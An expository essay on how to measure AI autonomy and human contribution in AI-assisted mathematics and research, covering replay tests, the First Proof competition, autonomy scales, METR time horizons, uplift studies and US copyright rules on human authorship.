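Asking an AI to try again gives it little information but can contribute more to the result than it seems to. If a mathematician replies "try again" to 20 wrong proofs and stops at the 21st, which is correct, the mathematician has in effect picked the best of 21 attempts. Error reports also contain little information but may take expertise to write. Pointing to the one faulty line in a 200-line proof supplies at most $\log_2 200$, or about 7.6 bits, but finding that line may require a specialist.

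*Bolzano* (2026) describes a research tool of the same name in which several AI agents work on a proof, another checks their work and another summarises it for the user, who can give instructions before the next round. One result in complexity theory came after an expert advised Bolzano to try a different strategy.

In *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), the AI's share of the work varied by phase. A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong supplied a function that reduced the conjecture to an optimisation problem in 14 variables and gave the proof its overall strategy. The AI then led the work of solving that problem. It had no human input in another phase, which extended the argument from a special case to the general one. A single code for the whole proof would hide these differences, so each phase of a long project needs its own code.

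Coders should go by what a message contains, not how the person phrased it. "Have you considered induction?" is a direction even though it is a question. Barreto's question about extending the first proof for Erdős Problem 728 was also a direction, because it suggested building on the existing argument. A message that does two things gets two codes. Two people should code the transcript independently. They should code each message before reading further, because a hint looks more important to someone who knows it worked.

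It also matters where the person got the idea. If they copied a promising strategy from one of the AI's earlier attempts, they chose the strategy, but the AI came up with it.

### The replay test

The codes don't show whether the AI needed the message. To find out, an evaluator can go back to the moment of the intervention and run the rest of the session again:

1. Restore everything as it was just before the message, including the conversation, the files, the version of the model and the remaining budget.
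2. Send the original message and let the AI finish. Do this 20 times.
3. Restore the same state, send a neutral message such as "Please continue" instead, and let the AI finish. Do this 20 times too.
4. Compare the two success rates.

After the first message, the AI should get only neutral messages in both sets of runs, because the person's later messages replied to particular things the AI had written and might not write again.

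Suppose the AI succeeds in 14 of 20 runs with the original message and in 3 of 20 with the neutral one. The content of the message then has a counterfactual contribution of 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points.

Repeated runs are as essential here as in the graded-hint test. The mathematician Naskręcki analysed eleven attempts by one language model at a research problem under identical conditions, and only one produced the right answer. If somebody had sent a useless hint during that attempt, a single replay without the hint would probably have failed, making the hint look decisive.

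The control is a neutral message, such as "Please continue", which gives the AI the same extra turn without the information in the original message. Silence would remove the extra turn as well, because a chatbot that has finished its turn does nothing until somebody replies. Comparing the original message with silence would therefore credit the message with all the work the AI did afterwards, including work that a neutral message would have prompted equally well.

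With a third set of runs, an evaluator can measure both effects. If the AI never succeeds when nobody replies, the extra turn in this example adds 15 points and the content of the message adds another 55. Software could have supplied the extra turn, as the openJiuwen harness did when it prompted GPT-6 Astra to continue. Silence is still the right control for testing whether the AI would have finished with nobody there.

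For an error report, a useful additional version is "Please check your proof for mistakes". If the AI finds the mistake about as often after this message as after the original, it needed someone to ask for a check but didn't need to be told where to look.

*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) describes a similar test on a real proof, using hints in a prompt. One member of the team had already found a long proof, and the team wanted a shorter one. They gave GPT-5.5 Pro the problem with a short list of hints, then kept removing hints and checking whether some runs still recovered the main steps. With no hints, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof. This suggests the hints mattered, but the tests without hints were informal and the team gives no success rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

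### Two entries to First Proof

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI attempted the same ten problems with very different amounts of human help. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set the problems in *First Proof*, using questions that had come up in their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less and had not posted the answers online. They released the problems on 5 February and the answers on 13 February, and asked participants to share complete transcripts of their work with AI.

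The organisers of First Proof, a maths test for AI, gave the AIs they tested one attempt at each question, with no follow-up, although they expected more interaction to produce better answers. The AIs got two of the ten questions right, according to *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026). Some outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and AI. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked of such cases, "how do we judge how much is human and how much is AI?"

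Google's team kept people out of the work almost entirely. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team pasted the problem statements unchanged into their agent, Aletheia. Gemini 3 Deep Think then followed a fixed prompt to check each candidate solution, repair small flaws and write it up as a formatted document. The team sent no other messages, not even to ask about steps they didn't understand.

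They had considered whether such questions would be acceptable. A reviewer's request to clarify a technical point may contain no mathematics, even if it leads the AI to make its argument more rigorous. But on problems this hard, only an expert would know which point to ask about, so in the coding scheme above the question is closer to an error report than to permission.

The team chose between solutions from two versions of Aletheia built on different models. By the majority view of the experts consulted, one version solved four problems and the other five, and the team's preferred solutions were correct on six. A coin toss for each problem would have given 4.5 correct solutions on average, so the team's judgement added about one and a half.

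OpenAI's staff were much more involved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an internal model, still in training, that ran "with limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. For some proofs, they got feedback from experts and asked the model to expand or clarify parts. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. OpenAI admits the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. It believes at least five of the solutions are likely to be correct, but no longer counts a sixth among them.

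Recommending a particular strategy counts as a direction, even though OpenAI uses the word "retrying". If the strategy came from the model's own earlier attempt, the staff contributed the judgement that it was worth pursuing. The requests to clarify count as error reports if an expert picked out the weak points. The exchange with ChatGPT may have involved no human ideas, and a harness could have relayed the same messages.

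The help could be as specific as naming a proof technique. According to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), OpenAI's prompt for Problem 6, a question about networks, began "Try using a BSS barrier type argument". The initials stand for Batson, Spielman and Srivastava, and the last two were among the people who set the First Proof questions. Anthropic's objection that the hint greatly narrowed the search is fair, though Anthropic competes with OpenAI. Neither version of Aletheia, working without hints, returned a solution to Problem 6, but this doesn't show how much the hint mattered, because Aletheia's models and harnesses also differed from OpenAI's.

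The replay test could show how much the hint was worth, but OpenAI would struggle to run it. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that staff didn't keep clear records of the transcripts. The model was also still being trained during the week. It could solve Problems 9 and 10 early on, then solved Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4. The later successes could have come from the extra training, the guidance, or both. OpenAI later proposed a prompting method meant to get similar results without the human guidance, but The Stack reports that OpenAI had tried it on only one of the proofs.

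It is less clear whether OpenAI broke any rules. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a commentary on the project, says the human input was strictly against the rules. The project's website did say that the AI shouldn't rely on people for any mathematical idea, but Feng and colleagues describe the February round as an experiment without clearly defined rules. Either way, OpenAI's five and Google's six don't measure the same thing.

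Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the two companies solved eight of the problems at least partly, compared with three for everyone else. The article lists undisclosed human input as one possible reason for the gap, along with unreleased models and better harnesses. For the second round, the organisers ran all the tests themselves and allowed no interaction once a system had started.

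Human help can also pass unnoticed from one AI project to the next. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how the system Archon worked on Lean versions of Problems 4 and 6, starting from OpenAI's solutions. Even if nobody had intervened while Archon was running, the solution it started from for Problem 6 would still have depended partly on the hint.

### Grading before and after an edit

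Editing comes after the AI has finished, so the evaluator can compare the versions before and after. The simplest comparison is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Edit distance doesn't measure how much an edit matters to the result. In a proof of 12,000 characters, changing a minus sign to a plus has an edit distance of 1, less than 0.01% of the text, but it may make an incorrect proof correct. A full rewrite can change most of the characters without changing the argument.

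People wrote the final versions of all of Aletheia's research papers, even the one whose mathematics came entirely from the AI, because Feng and colleagues believe that only people can take responsibility for a paper. Measuring contributions to that paper by edit distance would give its human writers most of the credit for a proof to which they had added no mathematics.

A short addition can also be the hardest part of a proof. Expert referees in the second round of First Proof found that AI solutions often covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and skimmed over the most difficult steps. An editor who replaces "by standard arguments" with half a page of proof may have resolved the proof's main difficulty.

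A better method is to have experts grade the work before and after the edit. The evaluator saves the AI's last version, puts it and the edited version in the same format, and gives them to graders who don't know which one they have. Each grader should see only one version, since someone who has read a corrected proof, for example, will know where to look for the error in the original. The difference between the grades measures how much the editing improved the work.

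In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a scale that would suit this purpose, although they applied it only to unedited AI solutions. The four grades were "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" and "reject", and the first two counted as a pass. Referees chose "minor revisions" over "major revisions" if they thought a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix the problem without anyone checking the result. The solutions had animal names so that the referees wouldn't know which system had produced them.

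The organisers also told referees that a comprehensible and correct solution must get at least "minor revisions", however badly written it was. Polishing the prose of such a solution therefore can't turn a fail into a pass, so an edit that raises a proof from "major revisions" to a pass has probably supplied significant mathematics. In the second round, seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution from the four systems. For two others, the best solution needed major revisions, so a later claim that AI had solved either of them would depend heavily on what an editor had added.

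Several graders should read each version, because experts can agree about the mathematics and still give different grades. Five of the seven experts who read Google's solution to Problem 8 in the first round called it correct. The other two considered it incomplete, but none of the seven found an error. They disagreed about how vague a proof could be and still be publishable after minor revisions. With so few graders, a different panel might have reached a different verdict on the same text, and an evaluator could mistake that difference for the effect of an edit.

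If an editor made several changes, the evaluator can undo them one at a time and have each version graded. Tian and Narayanan note that rewriting a proof can expose missing conditions or hidden assumptions, so changes meant only to improve the style may need testing too. Software is easier to assess because the evaluator can run the same tests on the program before and after the edit. For an essay, graders have to judge the writing as well as the content, since style is part of its quality.

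A higher grade after a person's edit shows that the edit improved the work, but the AI might have been able to make the same improvement itself. To test this, the evaluator can return the unedited version to the AI and ask it to check the work. Google's fixed prompt included a step like this, and the AI revised two of its First Proof solutions without a human editor.

### A record instead of a percentage

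A long collaboration may involve too many messages and edits to test each one. *Extremal Chowla Sets and Their Linear Analogues* (Aliabadi, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) instead records where each part of its results came from. The *order* of an element in a finite group is the smallest number of copies of it that combine to give the identity, the element that changes nothing. A Chowla set is a set whose elements all have order greater than the size of the set. For example, under addition modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a Chowla set because each has order 5 and there are four of them.

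The team, which included two Google researchers, used a version of Google's Co-Scientist system. They began with two broad prompts about how large Chowla sets can be and how many there are of each size. After reading the answers, a mathematician broke the problem into narrower questions and put them to the AI. People then checked the arguments, filled gaps, added missing conditions and wrote the final proofs.

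Aliabadi and colleagues mention the estimate that "approximately 80%" of the useful content came from the AI, but decline to treat it as a measurement because such figures are subjective. Their alternative is a table of 16 components, with the AI's output, its role in the paper and the human contribution for each. Four of them, in simplified form, are:

| Component | AI's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
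| Formula for the largest Chowla set in any finite group | Derived the formula | Checked the proof and simplified the explanation |
| How that size behaves as cyclic groups grow | Suggested directions | Supplied or substantially repaired the arguments |
| Upper bound for a related problem about fields | Identified the obstacle behind the bound | Corrected its scope and supplied a rigorous proof |
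| Numerical plots | None | Produced them by computer |

This is much more informative than "80%". A reader can see that the AI derived the central formula and that people did most of the work on the behaviour of large groups. A mathematician who disagrees about the importance of a component can weigh it differently.

The table is still the team's own account, and it records who supplied each part, not whether the other side could have supplied it. A second table, which traces the prompts, makes the credit for the central formula less clear. The AI derived the formula in response to a focused prompt, after a person had "isolated the correct abstraction" for it, according to that table. But an answer to one of the first, broad prompts had already contained much of the idea.

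Aliabadi and colleagues report that the AI's strongest work came when the mathematician had identified the right intermediate problem and stated it precisely. They did not compare this with work done without that guidance. To make that comparison, researchers could give the same system the two broad prompts, followed only by neutral messages, and count how many of the AI's contributions reappeared.

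## What do today's measures of autonomy record?

People who publish AI results seldom replay interventions or rerun the task without the hints. They usually describe autonomy with a level on a scale, a length of time or a speed-up. Every one of these measures holds some human help constant and leaves some unrecorded.

### A letter and a number for mathematics

Feng and colleagues graded the mathematics that came out of their work with Aletheia on two axes, borrowing the idea of levels from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. A letter describes who did the mathematics:

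- H, primarily human: people produced the core of the result, and the AI's part was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the authors could have written themselves.
- C, collaboration: people and the AI each contributed something essential.
- A, essentially autonomous: the AI produced the core of the result without any essential human intervention.

A number from 0 to 4 describes how significant the result is, whoever produced it. Level 0 is for results comparable to an olympiad problem or a student exercise, level 2 covers almost anything a reputable journal would publish, and level 4 is for landmarks such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Rating significance separately from autonomy makes readers less likely to take "autonomous" to mean "important". Three of Aletheia's four new answers to Erdős's questions are A0 and the other is A1. The paper on constants called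 eigenweights, for which Aletheia produced the mathematics without human intervention, is A2.

The letter measures how much of a result's mathematical content came from the AI. A result can get an A even if people posed the question, corrected small inaccuracies and picked it out from many failures. The letter also doesn't measure whether the AI was necessary. If a conversation with an AI leads mathematicians to the key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own, Feng and colleagues grade the result H, even if the research might never have happened without the AI.

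Feng and colleagues graded their own results, and at least one grade is open to question. Aletheia improved a bound that was crucial to a paper on the running time of certain decision-making algorithms. They gave the paper an H because its human authors could have supplied the AI's part. But they also report that Aletheia's bound was the best of all the human and AI attempts, and significantly better than the one the mathematicians had found, so an outside grader might well have chosen C.

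Self-grading can overstate or understate the AI's contribution. AI companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems did, and Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians now have one too, because crediting an AI brings publicity. Feng and colleagues offer the scale as a starting point and want the mathematical community to decide on any standard.

### The interaction card

A letter doesn't show the order of events, so Feng and colleagues also propose a *human–AI interaction card*, which lists the main human requests and AI answers in order and links to the full prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper has three requests, each for a different family of groups and each followed by a fully correct solution.

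The card for a C2 paper on networks is more revealing. Two mathematicians asked for a proof of an inequality, and Gemini Deep Think supplied it. They then posed a harder extension, and Aletheia outlined a proof containing the crucial ideas. The mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs of some steps. The letter C doesn't show that the AI supplied the strategy and people carried it out, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

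However, the card omits some curation. Feng and colleagues mention in a footnote that other models also received the harder prompt, but that only Aletheia's answer was useful. The card could have given the number of models and attempts in one line. The format suits short exchanges best, and the researchers accept that it may not work for messier projects.

### A scale for AI scientists

*Autonomous* means something stricter in *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific research. Its scale has five levels:

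| Level | Who does the research |
|---|---|
| L0 | People do all of it |
| L1 | People lead, and the AI helps with limited tasks such as summarising papers |
| L2 | The AI carries out substantial work, and people verify it |
| L3 | The AI leads, and people help when something goes wrong |
| L4 | The AI completes research without needing people for routine work |

The levels depend on who controls the workflow, who executes the tasks, who has the authority to validate the results and who is responsible for them. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 goes from an idea to a finished manuscript, but the survey places it at L2 because researchers still have to decide whether its results are valid and new. Automating more steps doesn't raise the level. The survey finds no mature example of an L3 system, which would have to choose, reject and continue lines of research without people routinely checking its decisions.

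The same work can be autonomous on one scale and not on the other, because the letter describes the content of one result while the level describes control over a process. Feng and colleagues give the eigenweights paper an A, but it would probably be L2 on the survey's scale, since people set each question and took responsibility for accepting the answers.

A single level also has to combine the survey's four criteria, even though an AI can lead on some and not others. For example, an AI that chooses the hypotheses and runs the experiments but needs a person to approve every conclusion leads on only two. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, instead classifies systems by which parts of research they connect, such as choosing experiments and running them in a laboratory, and leaves the degree of autonomy to be specified separately.

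### Do the raters agree?

There is some evidence on this from the developers of a small open language model. In the ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine core contributors each rated the autonomy of their AI agents on 11 kinds of task, from cleaning data to deploying the model. Their scale ran from L1, where the AI helps with individual steps, to L5, where it also sets the research objectives. At L4, the AI plans and carries out the work by itself but people still define the goal. The team then assigned each task a level by consensus. Five of the tasks show how the ratings and the assigned levels compare:

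| Task | The nine ratings | Assigned level |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and monitoring | One L3, seven L4, one L5 | L4 |
| Deployment | One L2, eight L4 | L4 |
| Model evaluation | One L1, one L3, seven L4 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | One L1, two L2, six L4 | L3 |
| Model architecture design | Two L1, six L2, one L3 | L2 |

The broad pattern is believable. Nobody rated the design of the architecture or the learning algorithm above L3, and nearly everyone rated deployment at L4. A single level for the whole project would have hidden this difference.

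Contributors agreed only moderately on exact levels. Across all 11 tasks, two contributors picked at random gave the same rating 53% of the time, compared with about 31% if they had drawn their ratings at random from the full set of 99. The team had written separate criteria for every task and level, so vague definitions can't explain all of the disagreement. Contributors may have used the agents for different parts of the same task. If so, the person who chose L1 for model evaluation and the seven who chose L4 could all have been right about their own work.

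Setting the final levels by consensus added another judgement. For four of the seven tasks assigned L3, most contributors had chosen L4. The team calls the assigned levels "consensus judgments informed by the ratings" and gives no formula for deriving them from the ratings. The final levels were more cautious than the ratings, to the team's credit, but a different team could have reported more autonomy from the same 99 ratings.

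### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, uses a measure that doesn't require anyone to judge autonomy. Its staff record how long people with relevant expertise take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AIs attempt the same tasks. An AI's *50% time horizon* is how long people take to complete the tasks that it has a 50% chance of completing.

METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, the curve gives the AI's chance of success as

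$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}},$$

where $H$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=H$, the chance is one half. With $H=12$ hours and $\beta=1$, the AI would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A time horizon is measured in the hours a person would need to do the task. An AI with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in 20 minutes, and it hasn't necessarily worked for 12 hours without help.

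AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the task set had few very long tasks and the AI could already do nearly everything in it.

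METR has since made the task set harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, gives evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

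A time horizon is measured with no human help during the task, but it still depends on the people who prepared the tasks. Suppose the salon owner complains that bookings keep disappearing. Before this complaint can become a test item, somebody has to collect the relevant files, write clear instructions and decide what counts as a fix. In ordinary work that preparation may be the hardest part, but the time horizon doesn't count any of it as human help.

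A 50% success rate also doesn't show who notices the failures. The scoring program finds them in a test, but a customer may have to find them by hand.

An AI's measured horizon also depends on whom METR times. A contractor who has never seen a program may take three times as long to repair it as the engineer who wrote it. If METR timed only the engineers who wrote the programs, and they were three times faster on every task, every AI's horizon would fall by two thirds. Horizons would still double at the same rate, because the same factor would apply to old and new models. But an error that grows with task length would distort the trend, and METR most often has to guess the human times for the longest tasks.

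Replacing the guesses would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Evaluators also choose the harness, which can change the result for the same model.

### Deployment logs

Companies can also measure autonomy from records of how people use their agents. Anthropic's 2026 study of agent autonomy in practice measures how long agents run, how often people interrupt them, and how often people let them act without approving each step. Logs like these cover real work, including badly specified tasks that no benchmark would contain. But the users, the tasks and the models can all change from one month to the next.

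Run length is the measure most easily confused with a time horizon. It measures how long the agent runs, so an agent that takes 40 minutes on a task looks twice as autonomous as one that finishes it in 20. Runs also get longer when users choose bigger jobs or when the agent waits for a slow test.

Interruptions are also hard to interpret, because their frequency depends on how the person supervises the agent. Someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt, since refusing a command has the same effect. Once that person switches to automatic approval, they can object only by stopping the agent, so interruptions may go up even though the agent has more freedom. Interruptions may also go down because the person has stopped watching.

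The use of automatic approval shows what people allow an AI to do without asking. If a team turns it on one Monday, the number of manual approvals falls to zero that day, but the AI is no more capable than it was on Sunday. So the logs are good evidence of how much freedom people give their agents, but weak evidence of what the agents could do without human help.

In its regular Economic Index reports, Anthropic has also used its records to estimate the longest tasks that succeed in real sessions. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, point out that this estimate measures the person and the AI together. The user picks a task that suits the AI, corrects its output, solves some parts and steers the rest over several turns. A five-hour figure from these sessions would therefore mean something different from a five-hour figure from METR's tests, even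 for the same model.

### Recovering a human gain

Another way to test an AI is to see how much of a known human achievement it can reproduce. An evaluator can take a recent improvement in how to train AI models, which people invented, and ask an AI that hasn't seen it to find one as good. If $s_0$ is the score with the old method, the fraction of the human gain that the AI recovers is

$$R=\frac{s_{\text{AI}}-s_0}{s_{\text{human}}-s_0}.$$

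If people had raised a score from 60 to 70 and the AI got it to 61.5, $R$ would be 15%.

This measure is more demanding than a time horizon because the AI has to come up with the idea as well as carry it out. People still supply the problem, the way of scoring it and, less obviously, the knowledge that the problem has a solution. Researchers at the frontier don't usually know that a better method exists.

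The human score is a hard standard because the evaluator chooses a method that worked and leaves out the researchers who tried to improve training and failed. An ordinary researcher with the same budget might also recover only a small part of the gain. To find out, the evaluator would need to give the problem to several people who hadn't seen the method.

The test also goes out of date. A newer model may have learned the human method in training, and remembering an idea produces the same $R$ as inventing it. Each new generation of models will need a test based on a human discovery too recent to be in its training data, and each new discovery will change the test's difficulty.

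### How much faster is Anthropic?

An *uplift* study compares people who have an AI with people who don't. METR tried to answer a similar question about a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). There was no version of Anthropic without AI to use as a control, so METR compared the company with its own past.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR based its main estimate of the speedup on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as over the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave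 estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

Some of the acceleration could be unrelated to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If Anthropic's rate of model improvement rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.18 times the old rate. Applying the same 80% to the lowest and highest estimates would put AI's contribution between 0.08 and 1.52 times the old rate.

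The 80% is an informed guess, and outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. METR also found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Asking staff how much faster they work is not a very good alternative. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

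Even a perfect estimate of the speed-up wouldn't measure autonomy. Suppose a programmer can fix 10% of a set of bugs alone and 70% with either of two AIs, so both AIs have an uplift of 60 percentage points. One AI fixes nothing unless the programmer directs it, while the other fixes 70% by itself and the programmer adds nothing. A trial of programmers with and without each AI would give identical results for both AIs, because it never tests either AI alone.

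The reverse can happen too. The agents that wrote the two rejected machine-learning papers worked with almost no help, but they wouldn't have sped up a research group that needed publishable results.

### Testing the team instead

Some researchers think the pair is the right thing to test. Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson call such a test a *centaur evaluation*, after the creature that is half human. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, their project describes the performance of a person and an AI as

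$$Y=f(K,L),$$

where $K$ is the AI's budget of tokens or computation and $L$ is the number of minutes of human time. The person's score without the AI is $f(0,L)$, the AI's score without the person is $f(K,0)$, and the team's score is $f(K,L)$. These are the same three scores as in the bug-fixing example, with the resources now made explicit.

The formula's most useful addition is $\partial f/\partial L$, the value of an extra minute of human time. Suppose an AI solves 20% of a set of problems with no human time, 55% with five minutes per problem, and 70% with thirty. Each of the first five minutes adds an average of 7 percentage points, and each of the next 25 adds 0.6, so the AI depends heavily on the first five minutes of help and very little on the rest. Two models with the same team score could gain very different amounts from human time, and the one that scores higher with no help is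 the more autonomous.

Counting minutes of human help has some of the same weaknesses as counting messages, so an evaluator would also have to report how expert the people were. The lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that benchmarks steer what developers build, and that testing AIs alone encourages developers to replace people. Such tests also reward confident answers and neglect skills that a partner needs, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. A more accurate AI can make a team worse if people can't predict when it will be wrong. Testing the AI alone would also have missed both effects in an experiment they cite, in which non-experts produced better work when an AI commented on their drafts, while experts did worse when the AI wrote the draft for them.

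The usual objections to testing with people are that it is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce because people vary in skill and motivation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that other fields handle this variation with careful experimental design. They also suggest keeping cheap standalone tests for screening, using AI models to play the human partner during development, and saving tests with real people for systems close to release. The middle stage needs caution because an AI partner may not get tired or make mistakes as real people do, and it would be unclear whether to count its contributions as human scaffolding or as part of the harness.

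Which score a risk assessment needs depends on the danger. Kulveit and colleagues are right that testing the AI alone could greatly underestimate the risk of misuse. But a team score can't replace the unaided score, $f(K,0)$, if the danger is an AI that acts without anyone's help, or against the wishes of the people running it. An AI whose team scores 70% could score 0% or 70% alone, and these call for very different precautions. Kulveit and colleagues also want to keep standalone tests, and give self-driving cars as a case that plainly needs them.

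The risk from automated AI research involves both figures. If AI doubles the pace of research, dangerous abilities may arrive sooner, even if people direct every experiment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Acceleration is a sensible trigger for such a warning. Someone would have to withdraw human direction and measure what happened to know whether the research would continue without it.

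## How does United States copyright law decide whether a person contributed enough?

Copyright officials see the same mixtures of human and machine work as evaluators of AI autonomy, but they have to decide whether a person contributed enough to count as an author, rather than what the AI did without people. In the United States, a person owns the copyright in a work as soon as they create it, but usually has to register it with the US Copyright Office before suing anyone for copying it. The Office examines about half a million applications a year. It has registered thousands of works made with AI, according to *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief it filed in a lawsuit over an AI image.

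### Authors before AI

Copyright protects *expression*, the particular form given to an idea, but not the idea itself. A novelist may write about two lovers from feuding families but may not copy another novelist's chapters about them. American courts worked out who counts as the author of an expression in disputes over a photograph, a telephone directory, a sculpture and a film.

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photographic portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph was the product of a machine and had no author. The Supreme Court held that Sarony was the author because the picture showed the results of choices he had made before the exposure. He had posed Wilde, arranged the costume, draperies and light, and drawn out the facial expression he wanted.

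*Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) set the minimum creativity required for copyright. Feist had copied listings from Rural's telephone directory. The Supreme Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which the labour of compiling the listings would have entitled Rural to a copyright. The Court held that an author has to add some creativity, though "even a slight amount will suffice", and that listing names alphabetically adds none.

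In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a charity conceived a sculpture of a homeless family and hired James Earl Reid to make it. The charity would have owned the copyright if Reid had been its employee, but the Supreme Court ruled that he was not. It described an author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The charity could still have been a joint author if it had contributed expression of its own. But the Copyright Office reads an appeals court's decision in the case to mean that commissioning a sculpture and giving the sculptor detailed suggestions isn't enough, because suggestions are ideas.

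Lower courts have ruled on people who gave even more specific instructions. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks their software should perform and how it should sort data. She was not an author, because she described the program but wrote none of it. By this reasoning, the salon owner who dictated a late-cancellation rule would not be an author of the code that applied it. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man asked a printer to combine a set of maps and directed the work in such detail that the printer only had to transcribe it. The court treated him as the author. A person can therefore be an author while leaving the execution to somebody else, if that execution is "rote or mechanical".

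In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), a federal appeals court refused to make Jefri Aalmuhammed, a consultant on Spike Lee's film *Malcolm X*, a joint author of the film. He had revised parts of the script, created at least two scenes and coached actors on set, and the court accepted that he might have contributed expression. It considered who had controlled the work, whether the contributors had shown that they meant to share authorship, and whether the film's appeal depended on both contributions, with no way to measure each one's share. The court said that control would often matter most, and Aalmuhammed had none because Lee was free to reject anything he suggested.

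The appeals court did not try to calculate anyone's percentage. American law normally gives two joint authors equal ownership, however unequal their contributions were. This resembles the Shapley value's equal split of a joint gain, except that the law divides ownership of the whole work equally.

### Five ways of contributing

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) applies these rules to AI, which cannot be a joint author because it isn't a person. Copyright protects AI output only if there was *sufficient human control*, meaning that a human author "determined sufficient expressive elements" (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). The Office sets no percentage, and its examiners decide case by case.

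| What the person did | What copyright covers |
|---|---|
| Used AI only as an aid | The whole work, as usual |
| Wrote prompts and nothing else | Nothing in the output |
| Gave the AI a work of their own to transform | Whatever remains perceptible of that work |
| Selected and arranged AI outputs creatively | The selection and arrangement |
| Modified an AI output creatively | The modifications |

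The idea of AI as an aid goes back to 1965, when the head of the Copyright Office asked whether a computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or had conceived and executed the work. Current examples include making an actor look younger, removing a crowd from a scene, finding errors in code and suggesting ideas to a songwriter. If the songwriter then writes the song alone, they are its only author, even if the AI supplied the idea that made the song worth writing.

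The U.S. Copyright Office says that whether an AI system counts as a tool depends on how someone uses it, not on its type. It registered a recording that appears to feature the country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, performed the song, and an AI model converted his voice into Travis's while preserving Dupré's phrasing and timing. The Office treated the model as a tool because the musical performance was Dupré's.

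A person's own work has to remain recognisable in the output. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses growing from it and had an AI system turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems remained visible, and the Copyright Office registered those elements. Kashtanova gave up any claim to the realistic lips, the lighting and the shadows. Another applicant had an AI system redo a photograph in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, partly because the photograph was no longer clearly visible in it.

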